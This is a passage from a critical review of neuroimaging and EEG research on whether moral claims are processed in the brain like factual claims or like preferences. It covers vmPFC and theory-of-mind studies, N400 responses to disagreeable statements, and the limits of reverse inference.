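In *Not as distinct as you think*, Theriault and Young (2018) summarized the scans as showing that activity for moral claims overlapped with activity for preferences "but not facts". They were replying to the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who argues that people experience moral demands as imposed from outside. They read him as saying that moral thinking borrowed mental processes that evolved for representing the world. If so, they argued, processing for morals and for facts should overlap at least somewhat, and they said their scans instead showed morals to be akin to preferences.

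The scans can't quite support that conclusion. A voxel counts as common to morals and facts only if both produce more activity there than preferences do. People read all 72 claims, so they must have used the visual cortex and language areas for both morals and facts. Those areas don't appear on the map of common activity because reading about preferences uses them too. The map would also miss any other process that people apply to all three kinds of claim, which could include a process for representing how the world is. For example, someone who agrees that having a drink is a good way to relax may well be representing something about drinks.

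The baseline also made overlap between morals and facts nearly impossible to find in the theory of mind regions, because facts produced the least activity in all five and so could hardly exceed preferences there. Theriault and colleagues checked seven regions elsewhere in the brain that are associated with working memory and have no special link to social thinking. They again found no sign that morals were closer to facts than to preferences.

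The overlap between facts and preferences is another reason for caution. The researchers noted that facts had more in common with preferences than with morals in the whole-brain maps. If this kind of overlap showed what sort of claim something is, facts would be like preferences too, and nobody concludes that. A simpler reading is that moral claims have some unusual feature that facts and preferences lack.

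### How both results can hold

Invented signal values for one patch of the vmPFC illustrate how these findings can be consistent with the similar acceptance effects that Harris and colleagues reported for ethics and mathematics. The values are negative because the signal there tends to fall below its resting level during these tasks.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | −5 | −7 | −6 |
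| Morals | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Preferences | −2 | −4 | −3 |

The acceptance contrast is 2 in every row, so accepting a moral claim looks just like accepting a fact.

Researchers who ignored the verdict would see only the last column, where morals exceed facts by 4 and preferences exceed facts by 3. This patch would therefore appear on the map of activity common to morals and preferences. It could not appear on the map common to morals and facts, because facts fall below preferences. Theriault and colleagues found this pattern in the vmPFC.

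Suppose that accepting a moral claim made no difference to the signal, so that it was −2 for both accepted and rejected morals. The average for morals would still be −2, and every content contrast would be unchanged. The 2017 results would therefore look the same whether or not moral claims have an acceptance effect like that of facts.

The example assumes that people accept and reject equal numbers of each kind of claim. If they accepted more morals than facts, part of any effect of acceptance would appear as a difference between morals and facts. In the scanner, average agreement was about 2.8 out of 4 for morals, 2.6 for facts and 2.4 for preferences. An effect of acceptance would therefore have raised activity for facts above preferences, but preferences produced more activity than facts. The differences in agreement are also too small to explain the large gap between morals and facts.

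Participants in the 2017 study rated their agreement with every claim, so the study could have tested for an acceptance effect. The researchers didn't report that comparison, and their whole-brain model had one term for each kind of claim and none for agreement. The closest thing to a test is an extra analysis in *Experimental Stimuli and best linear unbiased predictors (BLUPs)*, which relates activity to each person's own agreement ratings. Among moral claims, vmPFC activity rose slightly with agreement, as it would if there were an acceptance effect. The estimate was 0.006, with a 95 percent interval from 0.00001 to 0.012, which barely excludes zero.

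The estimates for individual claims allow a cruder check of whether vmPFC activity is higher for accepted claims. The average vmPFC estimate is 0.74 for the six moral claims written to win agreement and 1.03 for the six written to be rejected, the opposite of an acceptance effect. Preferences show a large difference in the expected direction (1.11 and −0.14), and facts show almost none (−0.69 and −0.60). However, each group has only six claims, and consensus is only a proxy for what each participant thought. The lack of an effect for morals also means little because this check shows none for facts either, where other experiments with firmer designs have found one. The vmPFC region here may also differ from the one in those experiments, because the researchers located it with stories about false beliefs, not by comparing accepted with rejected statements.

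### Thinking about minds as an explanation

To find out why morals and preferences produced similar brain activity, Theriault and colleagues used an item analysis, which relates the activity for each claim to features of that claim. They asked 18 other people how much each claim made them think about someone's experiences, thoughts, beliefs or desires. They also collected ratings of emotional intensity and computed measures such as sentence difficulty and word familiarity.

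The mental-state rating was the best single predictor of dmPFC activity. The researchers then put the rating and the kind of claim into one model. If morals and preferences produce more activity than facts only because they prompt thoughts about minds, the differences between kinds of claim should disappear once the model includes the rating.

| Predictor of dmPFC activity | On its own terms | In one model together |
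|---|---|---|
| Being a moral claim (compared with a fact) | 0.222 | 0.119 (p = .118) |
| Being a preference (compared with a fact) | 0.182 | 0.098 (p = .129) |
| Mental-state rating | 0.078 | 0.039 (p = .120) |

(The two category effects in the middle column come from one model that leaves out the rating.)

The researchers concluded that mental-state thinking almost entirely accounted for the overlap, but the dmPFC figures support a weaker claim. When the model included the mental-state rating, the gaps in activity between morals or preferences and facts shrank by a little under half. The rating's coefficient also halved and was no longer statistically significant. None of the three predictors in that model was clearly related to activity.

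This tends to happen when predictors carry nearly the same information. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether heat or school holidays increase ice cream sales, but has data only from a place where the holidays fall in the hottest weeks. Either factor predicts sales well alone, but neither does when both are included, because the data contain too few hot school days and cool holidays to separate their effects. Likewise, the facts in this study rarely prompted thoughts about minds and the other claims often did, so the model could not separate the effect of the rating from that of the category.

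The explanation fits other regions better. In the left temporoparietal junction, adding the rating cut the moral gap from 0.148 to 0.051 and the preference gap from 0.066 to slightly below zero. In the vmPFC, it cut the moral gap from 0.159 to 0.091 and the preference gap from 0.098 to 0.043.

Even if thoughts about minds fully explained the overlap, this would not make moral claims subjective, because many objective claims also require thinking about minds. "Most toddlers are afraid of strangers" is a fact about what toddlers feel. Someone who thinks cruelty is objectively wrong would also expect a claim about cruelty to bring suffering to mind. The 24 facts in the study concern things like airplanes, fish and breathalyzers, and none is about what people think or feel. Adding such facts would show whether the dmPFC distinguishes subjective claims from objective ones, or only claims that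 make people think about minds from claims that don't.

### Moral claims that seem more like facts

In the 2020 reanalysis, Theriault and colleagues compared the moral claims with one another. A new online group of 49 people rated the claims on 7-point scales. On the scale for how fact-like a claim was, "Driving after drinking heavily is a stupid and selfish way to behave" scored 3.9, while a claim that school libraries should ban Harry Potter for idolizing witchcraft scored 1.3. Moral claims that most people accept were generally rated more fact-like.

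Across the 24 moral claims, activity in the theory of mind network was lower for those that people rated more fact-like and higher for those they rated more preference-like. In whole-brain maps, both relationships appeared in the temporoparietal junction on each side and were weaker in the vmPFC. Neither relationship appeared among facts or among preferences, whose ratings varied much less.

Fact-like moral claims still produced more activity than the average fact. The lowest estimate among the 24 moral claims was −0.74, for the claim about airlines risking their passengers' safety, while the average for facts was −1.11. Moral claims as a group produced more activity than facts or preferences, but activity fell as people rated a claim more moral, so the network's response doesn't seem to be driven by how moral a claim is.

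The reanalysis also weakened the 2017 explanation that moral claims engage the network so strongly because they make people think about minds. Three further groups of 44 to 48 people rated how much each claim made them think about mental states in general, about their own, or about other people's. On all three measures, preferences that prompted more such thoughts produced more activity in the network. Among moral claims there was no reliable relationship, and the estimates were slightly negative. If the explanation were right, the moral claims that prompted the most thoughts about minds should have produced the most activity.

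Theriault and colleagues proposed a different account, in which the brain constantly predicts what will happen and responds mainly to errors in its predictions. Almost everyone thinks drunk driving is wrong, so hearing someone say so reveals less about them than hearing that they want to ban Harry Potter. On this view, the theory of mind network responds to how much a claim would change one's picture of a person who made it, and people's sense that a moral claim is "objective" is partly a sense that everyone already agrees with it.

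Some of the individual estimates fit this account poorly. The highest of the 24 is for the claim that people should help their elderly neighbors clear snow, which is not a surprising opinion. Claims that mention a person produced more activity in all three categories, which may partly explain this high estimate.

*Social prediction in the Theory of Mind Network*, by Kim, Theriault and Young, reports results from a second task in the same scanning sessions that further complicate the prediction account. Participants read stories in which someone made a moral decision and a hidden motive later came to light. Activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the precuneus rose when the new information contradicted the reader's impression of that character. It did not reliably rise with how far the conduct broke social norms or how rare such conduct is. But the prediction account relies on surprise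 about people in general to explain activity for the moral claims, since those claims had no named speaker. Kim and colleagues suggested that the relevant kind of surprise depends on the task. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

They also noted that the data date from 2012 and 2013, that they had not preregistered the study, and that low statistical power calls for caution. They were writing about the stories, but the sentence findings have a similar weakness. The 2017 and 2020 brain results come from the same 25 people, so the reanalysis isn't a replication.

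Agreement may also explain the gradient. Moral claims that people agreed with more produced less activity, and these were largely the claims they found fact-like. Theriault and colleagues acknowledged that their design cannot separate the effect of agreement from the effect of seeming fact-like. They suggested testing people whose views are in the minority where they live, such as a conservative in a liberal city. If the network responds to how predictable an opinion is, an opponent of abortion living there should show less activity for a popular pro-choice claim than for an unpopular pro-life claim they agree with. If it responds to personal disagreement, the pro-choice claim should produce more activity.

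## Brain responses to statements that conflict with a person's views

fMRI measures a slow blood response, so a scan blends the brain activity from reading a claim, judging it and reacting to it. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp and can follow these steps millisecond by millisecond. It gives only a rough idea of where in the brain a signal starts, so it can't show whether the vmPFC or the dmPFC is responsible. Because the response to a single word is tiny compared with the brain's background activity, researchers average many trials, aligned to the moment the word appeared.

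### The N400 and false statements

The N400 is a dip in this trace that begins about 250 milliseconds after a word appears and peaks at around 400. *Category Mistakes Electrified* credits its discovery to the psychologists Kutas and Hillyard, who had people read sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks." "Socks" produced a larger dip than "butter." Most words produce some N400, and words that fit their context badly produce a larger one. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Regression analyses of event-related brain potentials dissociate general reading experience* lists three proposals: the effort of combining a word with its context, the effort of retrieving its meaning from memory, and the difference between the word a reader predicted and the one that appeared.

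A word can also fit badly because it makes the sentence false. In 2004 Peter Hagoort and colleagues recorded 30 people reading sentences such as "The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded." Dutch trains are yellow. Other versions replaced "yellow" with "white", which makes sense but is false, or with "sour", which makes no sense. Both replacements increased the N400, which began and peaked at the same time in each case, and "sour" increased it slightly more. In an fMRI experiment with the same sentences, both also increased activity in the left inferior prefrontal cortex. Hagoort and colleagues concluded that people check a sentence against what they know while they work out what it means, not afterwards.

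*Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* cites two later replications of the experiment. The conclusion about timing is less secure, because in *From literal meaning to veracity in two hundred milliseconds*, nonsensical words affected the brain response before false ones did.

The N400 seems to depend on what a well-informed reader would expect next, not simply on whether a statement is false. In ordinary sentences, the expected word is usually one that makes the sentence true. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences* describes an experiment in which people showed a larger N400 to "A bee is not a truck", which is true, than to "A bee is not an insect", which is false. The relation between bees and insects seems to have mattered more than whether the sentence was true. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the truth Is not too hard to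 handle*, found that false words did produce the larger N400 when the negated sentence was a natural thing to say.

### Statements that clash with moral values

Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues (2009), in *Right or Wrong?*, used EEG to study moral disagreement. They recruited 21 members of a strict Christian party in the Netherlands, which admitted only men at the time, and 22 nonreligious men who voted for parties with opposing programs. Participants read survey statements one word at a time and rated their agreement. Each of the 90 main statements had two versions that differed in one evaluative word, such as "I think euthanasia is an acceptable course of action" and the same sentence with "unacceptable".

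As in the scans of Christians and nonbelievers, the two groups rejected opposite statements, so wording can't explain a response that both share. Van Berkum and colleagues found three such responses:

| Time after the word | Voltage for objectionable words, compared with agreeable ones |
|---|---|
| 200–250 ms | 0.50 microvolts more positive |
| 375–425 ms | 0.50 microvolts more negative (the N400) |
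| 500–650 ms | 0.46 microvolts more positive |

Both groups showed the same pattern, but in response to opposite statements. The pattern disappeared in control sentences such as "I think it is acceptable that people consider euthanasia", where the evaluative word comes before the reader knows the topic.

Emotional pictures and words also produce a late positivity, which is usually larger for unpleasant ones. Van Berkum and colleagues therefore took the late positivity as a sign that people gave extra attention to something aversive. They had not expected the early positivity, and suspected it was the start of the same long wave, which the N400 then briefly canceled.

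The researchers analyzed only trials in which a participant strongly agreed or strongly disagreed, in line with his group. The comparison is therefore close to an acceptance contrast for moral claims (rejected minus accepted). Adding milder answers shrank all three effects, as one would expect if the responses depend on how strongly a person disagrees.

Only one of these three effects, the N400, matches what Hagoort and colleagues found for false statements in 2004. It was much weaker for clashes with values, which accounted for 11 percent of the relevant variation in the N400, compared with about 49 percent for false statements. This comparison is only rough because the studies had different designs.

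The early and late positivities appear only in the study of values, but this is weak evidence that they are specific to values, because Hagoort and colleagues focused on the N400 and Van Berkum and colleagues had no false factual statements for comparison. Other experiments have found late positivities without a moral conflict. In *Yes, You Can?*, false general-knowledge statements produced an N400 followed by a late positivity. In *Climate change, vaccines, GMO*, the names of controversial technologies produced a larger late positivity than those of uncontroversial ones. The late positivity may reflect how much a subject matters to people, whether or not the subject is moral.

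The N400 result is also compatible with several views of moral judgment. Van Berkum and colleagues suggested that a strict Christian who reads "I think euthanasia is an" may already expect "unacceptable". If so, "acceptable" is surprising in the same way as "white" in a sentence about Dutch trains, and it would be equally surprising whether the reader's opposition to euthanasia were a belief or an attitude. They also suggested that the word's emotional impact may lead readers to process its meaning more intensely, or that "good" and "bad" may be part of what a concept like euthanasia means to a person.

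### Later tests with voters and readers

Attempts to extend the N400 result to politics have had mixed success. *Early EEG responses to pre-electoral survey items reflect political attitudes* (Galli, Angelucci et al., 2021) studied 69 Italians who later voted for populist or mainstream parties. On economic issues, each group showed a larger N400 to statements that contradicted its views. This effect did not appear on cultural issues such as immigration, even though the groups' answers clearly differed. People can therefore disagree with a statement without showing a larger N400.

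Mahieux, de-Wit and colleagues (2024), in *The N400 effect captures nuances in implicit political preferences*, tested 55 students in Texas before the 2022 election for governor. Democratic voters showed a larger N400 to pro-Republican statements, as expected. Republican voters did not show a larger N400 to pro-Democratic statements, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The researchers proposed that the N400 reflected implicit preferences that differed from what the Republicans reported. This is possible, but it makes the idea hard to test, because results can then count as support whether or not they match people's answers. The endings of the pro-Republican statements may also have been less predictable. The researchers checked that the two sets of endings had similar emotional tone, but this doesn't rule out a difference in predictability. The Republicans in the sample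 also agreed less consistently with their party than the Democrats did with theirs, so the two groups did not hold neatly opposite views.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared moral and factual problems in *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*. Their 33 participants read sentences such as "So she sped up the car immediately" after one of three introductions, in which children were crossing the road in front of the driver, the car had no gas, or the driver was running late. The target words were the same in all three cases, and participants read for comprehension without making judgments.

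The moral violation produced a lasting positivity that began at about 300 milliseconds, and the implausible version produced a weaker, later one. Ratings of each scenario's morality helped to predict the size of the late wave even after controlling for plausibility, but plausibility added nothing reliable to the moral ratings. The moral ratings were closely related to ratings of emotional strength, however, so the wave may reflect emotion. Neither violation produced a larger N400 than the neutral version. Implausible sentences normally do, so the lack of a larger N400 for moral violations is weak evidence about morality. Meng and colleagues suspected that the late positivity had hidden the N400 difference.

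In *Online processing of moral transgressions*, Leuthold, Filik and colleagues also had people read short texts about everyday behavior and found a positivity for unacceptable conduct from about 320 milliseconds. However, *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* reports a larger late positivity for morally charged words than for neutral ones, but not for morally incongruent words compared with congruent ones.

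These reading studies examined responses to wrongdoing, whereas the 2009 survey examined responses to statements people disagreed with. A reader who is upset that the driver sped up toward the children has no reason to doubt that she did it, and would agree that it was wrong. The reader's response therefore isn't evidence of what happens when a person rejects a moral claim. Only the survey design tests that, and it would need factual statements that people reject just as firmly to show whether rejecting a moral claim is different.

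### Counterarguments in the scanner

EEG shows how the brain responds in the first second after a person encounters a statement that conflicts with their views. Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris (2016), in *Neural correlates of maintaining one’s political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, used fMRI to study how the brain responds when people have time to consider arguments against their views. They scanned 40 committed liberals, each of whom strongly agreed with at least eight political statements, such as "Abortion should be legal", and at least eight non-political ones, such as "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb".

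In the scanner, participants saw a statement and then five challenges to it, for ten seconds each. They then rated the statement again on a scale from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 7 (strongly believe). The researchers exaggerated or distorted some of the challenges to make them persuasive, and gave participants the facts afterward. For example, one challenge to the claim that the US should cut its military budget was that Russia had nearly twice as many active nuclear weapons as the US, when it actually had fewer.

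Belief fell by an average of 0.31 points for the political statements and 1.28 for the non-political ones. In a follow-up several weeks later, which 34 people completed, belief was still 0.20 points below its original level for political statements and 0.75 below for non-political ones.

The default mode network, including the precuneus, posterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex, was more active while people read challenges to political statements than while they read challenges to non-political ones. The researchers linked this to thinking about one's identity and searching memory for replies. Participants also spent slightly longer reading the political challenges, which makes it less likely that their minds were wandering. Challenges to non-political statements produced more activity in the orbitofrontal and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, areas that help people change a learned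 response.

When the researchers compared individual statements, those that people defended most firmly produced more activity in the left dmPFC and less in the left orbitofrontal cortex. But people generally changed their views least on political statements, so this analysis partly repeats the comparison between political and non-political statements, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged. The dmPFC is also more active for moral claims and preferences than for facts, even when nobody is challenging them. Its activity here could therefore reflect the statements' content rather than how firmly people defended them. A correlation within the political statements alone would be better evidence, but there were only nine of them and opinions about them barely changed.

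The evidence for emotion comes from differences between people. Those who changed their minds less had more activity in the amygdala, a deep structure that responds to threats and other emotionally important things, and in the front upper part of the insula. The correlations were modest (0.36 and 0.35). With 40 people, their p-values are about .02 and .03, which would not meet the .0125 threshold set by a standard correction for testing four regions. Neither region was more active for political challenges than for non-political ones.

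Because political opinions changed so little, the researchers measured each person's resistance using the non-political statements. The link between resistance and the amygdala and insula, if it is real, therefore concerns mostly factual claims like the one about Edison. It gives no reason to think that emotion protects only moral or political convictions.

### Political conviction, moral judgment and evidence

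Political statements are not the same as moral ones, and the two kinds of statement in this experiment differed in two ways at once. Most of the political ones were about what should be done, and most of the non-political ones were about what is the case:

| | What should be done | What is the case |
|---|---|---|
| Political | "Abortion should be legal" (tested) | Human activity is warming the climate (not tested) |
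| Not political | People should keep their promises (not tested) | "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb" (tested) |

The experiment can't show whether people resist because of their political identity or because the claim is about what people should do. Political identity would be the better explanation if they defended the claim about the climate as firmly as the one about abortion, and the second explanation would be more likely if they defended promise-keeping as firmly.

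Political convictions can resist counterarguments and still be ordinary beliefs that respond to evidence. Suppose one person is 99.9 percent sure of a claim, another is 95 percent sure of a different claim, and both choose 7 on the scale. Each then reads arguments that ought to cut the odds by a factor of ten. The first person's odds fall from 999:1 to about 100:1, which is still 99 percent. The second person's fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1, or about 66 percent. Participants had probably heard arguments about abortion many times, and few are likely to have questioned what they learned about Edison. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that people who knew more about politics could have spotted the distortions in the political challenges more easily.

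People also resist evidence against their factual beliefs. The non-political beliefs started at 6 or 7 on the scale and fell by an average of 1.28 after five challenges in a row, so most people still leaned towards believing them. People who held on to their political beliefs also tended to hold on to their non-political ones (correlation 0.52).

The challenges also did not directly test moral belief. Russia's nuclear arsenal is relevant to the American military budget only for someone who already has a view about what the military is for. A participant could accept the fact about Russia's arsenal, keep that view and still want a smaller budget. To test whether moral judgments respond to reasons as factual beliefs do, researchers would need to challenge the moral premise itself, for example by showing participants that it conflicts with another of their principles.

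## Other explanations for shared medial prefrontal activity

The vmPFC signal is higher when people accept a statement than when they reject it, and higher for moral claims than for facts. Neither difference is enough to establish what the vmPFC is doing, because the region also responds to things unrelated to accepting statements. According to the background in *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2022), the vmPFC signal rises with expected rewards, how pleasant people find something, how much they would pay for it and the expected value of a lottery. A vmPFC response to "Lying is wrong" could therefore mean that the person believes the statement, likes it, feels sure of it or finds it easy to judge.

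### From brain activity back to a mental process

Reverse inference means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), described the usual argument. Earlier studies found region Z active during process X, a new study finds region Z active, and so the new task must involve process X. The argument is invalid because another process could have activated region Z, just as a sprinkler rather than rain could have made a lawn wet. It would work only if region Z were active only during process X.

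An invalid argument can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) ÷ [P(activity | process) × P(process) + P(activity | no process) × P(no process)]

Here P(process) is the probability, before anyone looks at the scan, that the task involves the process. P(activity | process) is how often the region is active when the process occurs, and P(activity | no process) is how often it is active when the process doesn't occur.

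Poldrack tried the formula on Broca's area, a left frontal region best known for its role in language. A database called BrainMap then held 3,222 comparisons from published scans, which divided as follows:

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in Broca's area | 166 | 199 |
| No activity there | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19 percent of the language comparisons and 8.5 percent of the others. If the odds that a task involves language start out even, activity in the region raises the probability to 0.191 ÷ (0.191 + 0.085), or 69 percent. The ratio of the two rates, about 2.3, is the Bayes factor, the number by which the activity multiplies the odds. By convention, a Bayes factor under 3 is weak evidence. Even odds may also be too high a starting point, since only 27 percent of the comparisons in the database involved language. With 27 percent as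 the starting probability, the result is 45 percent.

The vmPFC is probably a worse guide than Broca's area, because so many tasks affect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its signal rises in 80 percent of tasks in which people accept something as true and in 60 percent of tasks in which they don't. If the two kinds of task are equally likely to begin with, a rise in the signal increases the probability of acceptance to only 57 percent. Even if acceptance always raised the signal, the probability would be only 63 percent. The 60 percent figure limits the inference, and a better study of acceptance would not lower it.

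Activity in a smaller region can be stronger evidence of a particular mental process. When Poldrack shrank the cube around Broca's area from 40 millimeters wide to 4, the Bayes factor rose from 1.7 to 4.5. The vmPFC is large by this standard, and *Functional differentiation in the human ventromedial frontal lobe* (2020) divides it into six clusters with their own functional profiles. Two experiments that both report vmPFC activity may have found it in different clusters.

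Bigger databases have not removed the problem. Neurosynth, an automated successor to Poldrack's search, covers more than 14,000 studies. In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used it to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate, a region active in many kinds of task, is selective for pain. In *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani trace the resulting dispute. Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, objected that they had compared pain with only three other groups of terms, so pain might simply fit better than a few poor alternatives. He also pointed out that Neurosynth gives every process a starting probability of 50 percent, although pain came up in 3.5 percent of the studies and memory in 16 percent. If activity multiplies the odds of each process by four, both reach 80 percent from the default start, but from their actual shares memory reaches 43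 percent and pain 13 percent. Yarkoni conceded that the shares in a database don't show how common a process is in life either.

Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish between treating the conclusion of a reverse inference as established and treating it as a hypothesis worth testing. The vmPFC results are much better suited to the second use. They suggest that accepting a moral claim and accepting a fact might share a process, and suggest which other processes an experimenter has to rule out.

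### Regions that recur in moral tasks

Single scanning studies are small, so researchers also pool their results. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 50 fMRI articles. The researchers modeled each reported peak of activity as a probability distribution over nearby locations, then looked for places where distributions from different experiments overlapped more than expected by chance. They analyzed dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several, separately from simpler tasks, such as judging an obvious wrong.

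The dmPFC, the precuneus and the temporoparietal junction on both sides appeared in both analyses. These are theory of mind regions, and Theriault and colleagues found more activity in all of them for moral claims than for facts. The vmPFC was less consistent. It appeared for the simpler tasks, particularly those that used statements instead of stories, but the dilemma studies alone produced no cluster there. Fu and colleagues still list it among the regions common to both, but it could not have passed a strict conjunction, so its inclusion probably comes from an analysis that pooled all the studies.

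The comparison tasks may explain why vmPFC activity did not appear for moral dilemmas. Most dilemma experiments subtract activity during non-moral dilemmas, which also make people weigh options. If weighing options activates the vmPFC, this subtraction removes that activity. Most experiments on simpler judgments subtract activity during neutral material or questions about meaning, which would leave the vmPFC activity in the result.

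An older meta-analysis suggests that the vmPFC responds to moral material even when people aren't asked to make a moral judgment. Sevinc and Spreng (2014), in *Contextual and Perceptual Brain Processes Underlying Moral Cognition*, pooled 40 studies and separated those in which people made moral judgments from those in which they only encountered moral material, for instance while deciding whether a photograph of wrongdoing was taken indoors. The vmPFC was active in both groups of studies. Their vmPFC peak for explicit judgments is about two millimeters from the one Fu and colleagues found, but this agreement is weaker evidence because the two meta-analyses share many experiments.

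Neither meta-analysis bears directly on acceptance. Fu and colleagues list comparisons such as moral judgment minus aesthetic judgment, moral sentences minus factual ones, and good behavior minus bad, but not accepted claims minus rejected ones.

The regions are not specialized for morality either. Fu and colleagues compared their maps with Neurosynth's maps for individual terms, and the best matches included "theory mind" and "mental states" as well as "moral". BrainMap holds 165 experiments, on all sorts of topics, that report activity in the vmPFC patch Fu and colleagues tested, and 322 that report it in the right temporoparietal patch. Greene and Young (2020), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, warn that the "moral brain" could grow to include the entire brain, at which point it would stop being a useful topic.

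### Value

Greene himself helped produce the main evidence that moral decisions use general machinery for valuing things. In *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms*, Shenhav and Greene (2010) had people choose between saving one life for certain and trying to save several without a guarantee of success. They scanned 34 people and varied both the number of lives and the odds, according to Harvard's *What's right for me?* (2010). A 40 percent chance of saving ten people, for example, has an expected value of four lives. The vmPFC signal followed this expected value, while other regions followed the number of lives or the probability separately. Shenhav and Greene compared the result with studies of choices about money and food, where the vmPFC also combines how good an outcome is with how likely it is.

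Hutcherson, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in moral choices. Separate regions represented emotional appraisals (how an action feels) and utilitarian appraisals (how much good it does), and the vmPFC seemed to combine them into one overall moral value. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, instead propose that the vmPFC regulates emotion in moral dilemmas.

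These experiments concern choices between actions, and it isn't obvious what a person values when judging whether a sentence is true. They may be valuing what the sentence describes. If so, vmPFC activity should follow how welcome a claim is, whether or not the person accepts it. "Smoking causes cancer" would produce a low signal even though almost everyone accepts it. Moral claims about good things, such as "Kindness is good", would produce a stronger signal than moral claims about bad things, such as "Torture is wrong".

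Pleasant content explains the existing acceptance studies poorly. Harris and colleagues reported an acceptance effect for arithmetic, and few people find "(2 + 6) + 8 = 16" pleasant. The effect also appeared for the non-religious statements in the 2009 study, where the false "Santa Claus really exists" is, if anything, more pleasant than the true "Santa Claus is a myth". Pleasant content could still enlarge the effect in particular studies, as flattery might have in the Mannheim experiment on personality traits.

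The other possibility is that people value being right. *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2020) makes the general point that an accurate decision has value whatever the options were, so recognizing that a statement fits what one already thinks might work as a small reward. This predicts the same acceptance effect for facts and morals, as Harris and colleagues reported, but it has trouble explaining why correctly rejecting a false statement is less rewarding than correctly accepting a true one. An experimenter could test it by asking "Is this false?" instead of "Is this true?" The vmPFC signal should then be higher for false statements if it follows the satisfaction of answering "yes", and unchanged if it follows acceptance of the statement.

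### Confidence

Maël Lebreton and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the vmPFC adds a second kind of value to the first: a person's confidence in their answer. People in their experiments rated things such as age, value or probability on a scale. Confidence tended to be highest at the ends of the scale and lowest in the middle, so the researchers used the squared distance from the middle as a proxy for it. In three fMRI datasets, vmPFC activity tracked this squared distance, even though nobody had asked the participants how confident they were.

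Suppose people rate statements from −3 (certainly false) to +3 (certainly true), and the signal tracks confidence, calculated as the square of the rating. Firm acceptance and firm rejection then both produce a signal of 9, so the contrast between accepted and rejected statements is zero. But if people are a little less firm about what they reject, and rate false statements −2 and true ones +3, the contrast becomes 9 − 4 = 5. A researcher who did not measure confidence would take this for an effect of belief. The same would happen with moral claims.

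Other work supports a confidence signal, with some complications. *Human VMPFC encodes early signatures of confidence in perceptual decisions* (2018) combines fMRI with EEG and finds that the signal arises close to the decision, before people commit to a movement. It may be an automatic assessment of how well the decision went. In *Absence of covert face valuation in Autism* (2021), activity in the brain's valuation regions rose with people's confidence about how likeable a face was, but only while they were rating likeability. When they rated something else about the same faces, activity in these regions did not rise with their confidence about likeability. So the vmPFC may respond to confidence in the answer a person is currently giving, and a scan of someone silently reading moral claims may not detect it.

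Value and confidence are also hard to separate. *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that people learning which of two options pays better feel more confident when the options differ more in value and when the one they choose is worth more. Activity that seems to reflect confidence could therefore reflect the values that influence it.

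In the two Mannheim experiments, the acceptance effect was in the same direction whichever answers people were more confident in. This is the best reason to doubt that confidence alone produces the effect. Confidence could still add to the vmPFC difference in some studies, including the 2008 experiment, which didn't measure confidence.

### Ease and self-relevance

Ease of judgment may still explain part of the acceptance effect in both Harris experiments. This explanation predicts that the effect should follow response speed for both facts and morals, and should reverse when the falsehoods are easy and the truths are hard. For example, most adults reject "2 + 2 = 5" faster than they accept "17 × 6 = 102". An ethical version could compare a grotesque claim that people reject at once with a true but qualified claim about, say, when a promise stops binding.

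Self-relevance may also explain the shared activity. The vmPFC is part of the default mode network, which Sevinc and Spreng link to thinking about oneself, to memory and to imagining other people's minds. The opinions a person accepts are in some sense their own, unlike those they reject. On this account, accepting a moral conviction should produce a larger effect than accepting an arithmetic statement. The Mannheim experiment on personality traits gives this account little support, because the acceptance effect did not differ reliably between statements about the participant and statements about other people. Self-relevance also does little to explain an effect for statements about Santa Claus.

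| What the vmPFC signal follows | Accepted minus rejected facts | Accepted minus rejected moral claims |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Positive | Positive, if people accept moral claims in the same way |
| How welcome the content is | Positive only if the true statements are nicer | Depends on whether the accepted claims praise or condemn |
| Confidence | Positive only if people are surer of what they accept | The same |
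| Ease | Positive only if people accept faster than they reject | The same |
| Self-relevance | Close to zero for sums and trivia | Positive for claims people identify with |

These accounts can all be partly right, because the signal in a voxel can rise for several reasons at once. Researchers could estimate each contribution in a single experiment if they collected ratings of pleasantness, confidence and personal importance for every statement, and chose statements for which those ratings weren't correlated. No acceptance study described so far has done this for moral claims.

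### Overlap without a shared code

Two judgments that raise activity in the same few millimeters of the brain may do so in different ways. Pain and social rejection are the best-known example. Earlier scans showed that both activate the dorsal anterior cingulate, and some researchers concluded that rejection literally hurts. In 2014 Choong-Wan Woo and colleagues scanned 60 people who had recently been through an unwanted breakup. Participants felt painful heat or harmless warmth on the arm, and saw photographs of their former partner or a friend.

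Pain and rejection activated overlapping brain regions. Woo and colleagues trained one classifier to tell pain from warmth and another to tell rejection from friendship, and tested both on people who were not in the training data. The pain classifier was right 92 percent of the time and the rejection classifier 80 percent, but each performed at chance on the other's task. Within the dorsal anterior cingulate, the patterns for pain and rejection were uncorrelated. The overlap was therefore not evidence of a common process, at least not one that fMRI patterns could detect.

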